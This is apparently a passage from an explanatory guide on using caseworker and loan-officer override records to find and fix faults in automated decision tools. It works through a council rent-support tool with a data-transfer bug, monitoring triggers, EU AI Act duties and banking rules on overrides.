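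Suppose the investigator compares the tool's saved inputs with the original applications. In 120 of the 1,000 claims, the applicant had listed a relative living in the home, but the tool never received that answer. The office uses an older online form, and the software that passes the form's answers to the tool skips the question about relatives. Larger households have a higher income limit, so the omission caused the tool to refuse 42 claims it should have approved. Caseworkers overrode 24 of those refusals and accepted the other 18.

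### From the finding to a repair

The council should rank faults by how badly they can harm people and how many people they affect, including people whose cases were never overridden. This fault causes only two or three overrides a week, but it has left 18 families without help they were entitled to, and some of them could fall into arrears and be evicted before an appeal succeeds. It should rank above, for example, a date formatting error that causes 200 overrides a month but harms nobody. The investigator also needs to check whether any other office uses the old form.

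The council then adds the fault to its risk register, a list of known risks that records who is dealing with each one and how.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tool wrongly refuses families because it does not receive relatives listed on the old form |
| Evidence | Restoring the missing answers changed 42 of 120 recommendations |
| Severity | High: arrears or eviction |
| Reach | One office, about four wrong refusals a week; caseworkers catch just over half |
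| Interim measure | Check the original form before accepting any refusal; start within one working day |
| People already affected | Reopen the 18 accepted refusals within five working days |
| Owner | Head of benefits |
| Repair | Provider to correct the data transfer within six weeks |
| Condition for closing | The tool receives every listed relative in four weeks of new claims |

If the tool recommends 30 refusals a week at this office and each check takes two minutes, the interim measure takes an hour a week. Over the six weeks before the repair, it could prevent about 11 wrongful refusals. A stricter measure would be to stop using the tool for claims made on the old form. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions to assess themselves, recommends giving staff the authority to halt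 a whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal.

The interim measure should raise the office's override rate, because caseworkers will catch refusals they would otherwise have accepted. Over ten weeks they could record 78 overrides instead of 60. Managers need to know this in advance, or they may think the fault is getting worse.

The council, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the tool), also has to notify the provider (the company that supplies it). AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, includes a model incident report about a faulty insulin pump in its non-binding guideline on monitoring AI systems after their release. The report describes the system's purpose, the abnormal behaviour, the number of devices affected, when the problem began, its impact and the action taken so far. It can also include the settings and a log extract. The council could add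 a few fictitious claims that reproduce the tool's fault, so that the provider's engineers don't need real applicants' files.

Suppose the provider corrects the data transfer and makes the tool withhold its recommendation if the section on relatives doesn't arrive. The provider should rerun the 120 affected claims, along with several hundred others to check that the change hasn't caused new errors. When a repair changes a learned model, replaying old cases may not be enough. Guidance from the OCC (2011), a US bank regulator, recommended testing the original and adjusted models side by side against real outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it would probably need further changes before replacing the original.

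### Why a lower override rate does not prove that the repair worked

After the repair, caseworkers at the small office choose I2 much less often, and the override rate falls from 6.0% to 3.7%. At least two explanations fit those figures:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Before | Repair works | Repair fails and caseworkers stop checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong refusals caused by the fault | 42 | 2 | 42 |
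| Overridden | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepted | 18 | 1 | 41 |
| All overrides | 60 | 37 | 37 |
| Override rate | 6.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The failed repair is a realistic danger because the council will have told caseworkers that the provider has fixed the problem, so they may stop checking the form. The I2 count could also fall because caseworkers have switched to another code or because fewer applicants live with relatives.

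The council can check the repair directly by comparing new application forms with what the tool received. About 12 claims a week list a relative, so four weeks provide about 48. If the tool received the answer in all 48, the true share of lost answers is probably below 6%, compared with 100% before the repair. Experts should also audit a random sample of accepted recommendations, because the repair may have introduced a different error that caseworkers haven't noticed.

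AESIA recommends a control sample for systems whose accuracy is hard to measure. In its example, a company uses AI to choose employees for promotion, but its human resources team continues to assess some employees without the tool. The company then compares the two sets of decisions. AESIA also warns that a system's measured performance can improve even when the system hasn't changed, because its own decisions influence the data used to judge it. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers to check medical AI against pathology results, which are less exposed to this problem.

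### An entry in the monitoring plan

One investigation uncovered the fault at the council, but the provider needs a routine for finding other faults. In post-market monitoring, the provider continually collects and analyses data on how a system performs in use. AESIA advises providers to document each indicator's data source, its normal range and the risk it relates to. They should also record how often each monitoring task is done, who is responsible for it and how that person reports the result.

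The rent tool's plan could include these entries:

| Metric | Trigger | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2 overrides at the small office, over four weeks | 9 or more in 400 recommendations | Provider's monitoring lead | Read the cases within 5 working days |
| Override rate across all offices, weekly | Below 5.2% or above 10.2% of 1,000 recommendations | Council's analyst | Explain the change within 10 working days |
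| Wrong recommendations among audited acceptances, quarterly | More than 6.8% of 600 | Independent audit team | Report to senior managers within 10 working days |

The first trigger is based on the rate at the other offices, where caseworkers choose I2 for 0.8% of recommendations. At that rate, the small office would reach nine uses of I2 in a four-week period by chance about once in 14 years. At the example's rate of 3%, it would reach nine in about 85% of four-week periods. The second trigger responds to falls as well as rises because a fall can mean that caseworkers have stopped checking. The third covers errors that produce no overrides, and its limit is three standard errors above the 4.33% found in the earlier audit.

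AESIA's own list of indicators is less useful for this purpose. Its suggestions for monitoring users include the number of logins, the number of interactions and the time between them, but not the override rate. A provider that used only this list might not learn how often caseworkers rejected the tool's advice. AESIA describes the list as a minimum and expects providers to add indicators based on their own risk assessment.

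### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to a British council's use of the tool in Britain. If the provider also sold the tool to an EU city that used it to decide who receives essential public benefits, the Act would classify it as high-risk. *Article 14 AI Act*, a guide by the consultancy ADVISORI, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the human oversight requirements. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the requirements start on 2 August 2028.

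Several articles of the Act bear on override records, but they leave organisations a lot of choice about how to use them.

| Article | What the Act requires | A sensible use of override data |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse an output | Record each override and its reason |
| 12 and 19 | The system logs events automatically, and the provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Log what the reviewer saw and decided |
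| 26 | The deployer assigns competent people to oversight, monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Send the provider regular counts of overrides and acceptances |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Include reason codes and audit results in the plan |
| 9 | The provider uses monitoring data to evaluate new risks | Link each confirmed fault to an entry in the risk register |
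| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | Check new clusters for signs of a serious incident |

None of these articles specifically requires reason codes or an override rate. A provider could meet its monitoring duty with other evidence, such as independent audits. Article 14 is mainly about what reviewers must be able to do. VDE, a German technology association, explains that the provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A city could therefore give its caseworkers a working override button without anyone analyzing how they use it.

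The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for some of the methods in earlier sections. The council waits a year to learn whether an applicant appeals or has to repay money. If it deleted its logs after six months, it could no longer match those outcomes to what the tool recommended and what the caseworker saw. It would need to keep the logs longer and justify doing so under data protection law.

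The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the European Commission's online text of the monitoring rule, includes an amendment from 2026. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for monitoring plans. The amended text instead calls for guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of high-risk systems such as the rent tool only three months between the guidance deadline and the start of their duties. AESIA's guideline predates the amendment and still gives the old deadline.

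Providers of some regulated products already have a monitoring plan under other EU laws. Article 72 lets them add the AI requirements to that plan if it gives an equivalent level of protection. Some financial institutions have the same option for their high-risk systems.

#### When a finding becomes urgent

Under Article 26, a deployer must stop using a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable, even if no one has found the cause of the fault. It must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A cluster of overrides alone may not meet this test, but a confirmed fault that denies families housing support might.

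Serious incidents have fixed reporting deadlines. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

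Whether a wrongful refusal of rent support counts as a serious incident depends on the rights involved, so the person doing the triage should ask a lawyer on the first day. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the incident's causes. Saving a copy of the faulty version and its logs is a sensible precaution in any case.

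#### Provisions in the US and Canada

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that plans for monitoring a system after deployment include ways to collect users' input and to handle appeals and overrides. Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use automated systems for many administrative decisions. The assessment includes questions about whether people can override the system's decisions and whether the department has a process to log those overrides. Neither document explains how to tell a justified override from a mistaken one.

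### How banks use overrides as evidence about a model

EU banking rules are much more specific. Large banks can use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and these estimates affect how much capital they must hold. A loan officer who overrides a rating to make a borrower look safer can therefore reduce a bank's protection against losses.

The EU's capital rules require banks to document overrides and analyse how the loans turned out. Under an EU regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), supervisors must check that a bank has a written policy on the permitted grounds for overrides and their maximum extent, and that it keeps the information from before and after each override. They must also verify that the number of overrides and the reasons for them do not point to significant weaknesses in the model.

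The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU banks, covers overrides in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). The guidelines cover estimates of the probability of default (PD) and of the loss if a borrower defaults (LGD). Banks should give staff a predefined list of reasons for overrides where possible, track overrides of both the model's inputs and its outputs, and compare the model's performance before and after overrides. If overrides make the predictions significantly worse, the bank has to correct how staff use them.

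This comparison can also show whether staff adjusted the model's estimate by the right amount. Suppose a model gives a group of borrowers a 6% chance of default, officers override it to 3%, and 4.5% of the borrowers default. The officers were right that the model overestimated the risk, but they overcorrected. A bank described this pattern in a question to the EBA about how to treat overrides when replacing a model. The bank also pointed out that developers can study the recurring reasons for overrides and add the missing information to the new model, which may make some overrides unnecessary.

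The EBA replied that banks should generally include past overrides when they match a model's estimates to observed default rates. Leaving them out could bias the estimates, because officers may have had information that the model lacked. If the old overrides no longer fit the new rating scale, the bank should adjust for this where it can and add a safety margin for the remaining uncertainty.

US regulators used to give similar advice. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, that described overrides as a sign that a model was not performing as intended or had limitations. According to the guidance, a model often needed revision if its override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved its performance. Consistent improvement is much stronger evidence that a model needs revision than a high override rate, because frequent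 overrides can also make decisions worse, as in the mid-Atlantic bail study.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that does not discuss overrides. The new guidance still encourages banks to compare predictions with outcomes and to adjust models that deteriorate, so banks have good reason to keep analysing overrides. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also announced plans to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

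Some regulators doubt that having a person review each decision is the right safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important. Override records could also support accountability, if senior managers have to explain what they did about the faults the records revealed.

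### Getting the records from deployers to providers

A provider can fix a fault for every customer, but the customers hold most of the evidence. If a fault causes two overrides a month at each of 20 councils, each council will probably attribute them to chance. The provider would see 40 overrides a month with the same reason code, but only if the councils shared their records.

The AI Act only partly solves this problem. Article 72 requires providers to collect relevant data, which deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers where relevant. Neither article specifies a regular supply of override records. The monitoring duty also excludes sensitive operational data from law-enforcement agencies, so the provider of a police tool may receive very little data.

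To fill the gap, the council could agree in its contract to send the provider a monthly table with the number of outputs shown, accepted and overridden for each model version, broken down by reason code and broad type of case. The table would leave out names and free text, and combine categories with very few cases so that nobody could identify an applicant. The contract could also require the provider to acknowledge a report of a serious fault within one working day, suggest an interim measure within three, and warn other customers who might have the same problem.

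The council also needs information from the provider. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methods, but still expects banks to monitor whether the model remains accurate and suitable for its purpose. The council should therefore keep its own copies of inputs and outputs, and have the right to rerun old claims on any version it has used. Otherwise it would depend on the provider to judge whether the provider's own product was at fault.

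Customers' reason codes will rarely match, as the varied lists at the ten US health organisations showed. Suppose the council records 20 overrides for wrong facts and 10 for missing facts per 1,000 recommendations, while another customer records 45 under "data problem". The provider can compare the council's total of 30 with the other customer's 45, but can't tell whether wrong or missing facts are more common at the second customer.

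A provider could define a short common list of reason codes and ask each customer to match its local codes to that list, while keeping the originals. Two people should check the matching independently, as with the coding of comments. A common standard may eventually help. AESIA's companion guideline on human oversight refers to prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development in December 2025.

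### Using the records against staff

Supervisors of EU banks must check that a bank analyses each staff member's overrides. This analysis can reveal an officer who keeps underestimating the risk of certain borrowers. But if staff expect to be punished whenever an override turns out badly, they will follow the model even when they think it is wrong.

The EDPS recommends that failures lead to a review of the whole system instead of a search for someone to blame. Managers can still track individual override rates if they treat an unusual rate as a reason to read the cases. An officer with many overrides may be the only person who has noticed a fault. The review should also include staff who rarely override, since they may be accepting outputs without checking them.

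A bank loan officer with a sales target has a financial reason to override a poor rating. To guard against this, the rules in the Official Journal of the European Union require that the people who approve rating overrides are not responsible for making or renewing the loans, and that their pay does not depend on lending. The same separation applies to overrides in retail lending. The council's closest equivalent would be to keep caseworkers' override rates, and the money their decisions save, out of their performance reviews.

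### Targets for the override rate

The EBA tells banks to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and to act when the rate exceeds it. This limit is useful if it leads someone to examine the model. But if managers treat it as a target, staff can meet it most easily by not recording disagreements.

The override rate can depend heavily on how a bank defines an override. In 1997, the OCC described banks that replaced a single cut-off score of 200 with a band from 190 to 210, sent applicants in the band to an analyst, and left them out of the override count. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below 210, including 300 in the band, and staff approve 150 of those 300 and 20 of the 700 below 190. The bank would report an override rate of 2.9% (20 of 700). The OCC considered this exclusion inappropriate and recommended using the upper score of the band as the cut-off, which would give a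 rate of 17% (170 of 1,000).

A minimum override rate would also cause problems. If a council had to show that caseworkers overrode at least 5% of recommendations, caseworkers could meet the target by changing harmless details, and the log would contain more overrides but no more useful information.

The EBA says banks should restrict overrides that make a borrower look safer, but not the scale of overrides that make the estimate more cautious. The council could likewise set no limit on overrides that restore help to a family, while still auditing them for mistakes. With the rent tool, a wrongful refusal can lead to someone losing their home, whereas the council can often recover an overpayment.

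The EDPS suggests reporting both override frequency and the error detection rate to management. Reporting them together makes a target harder to game. In the earlier example of a faulty update, the fall in the override rate could have looked like an improvement, but managers would have seen from the detection rate that caseworkers were missing most of the tool's errors.
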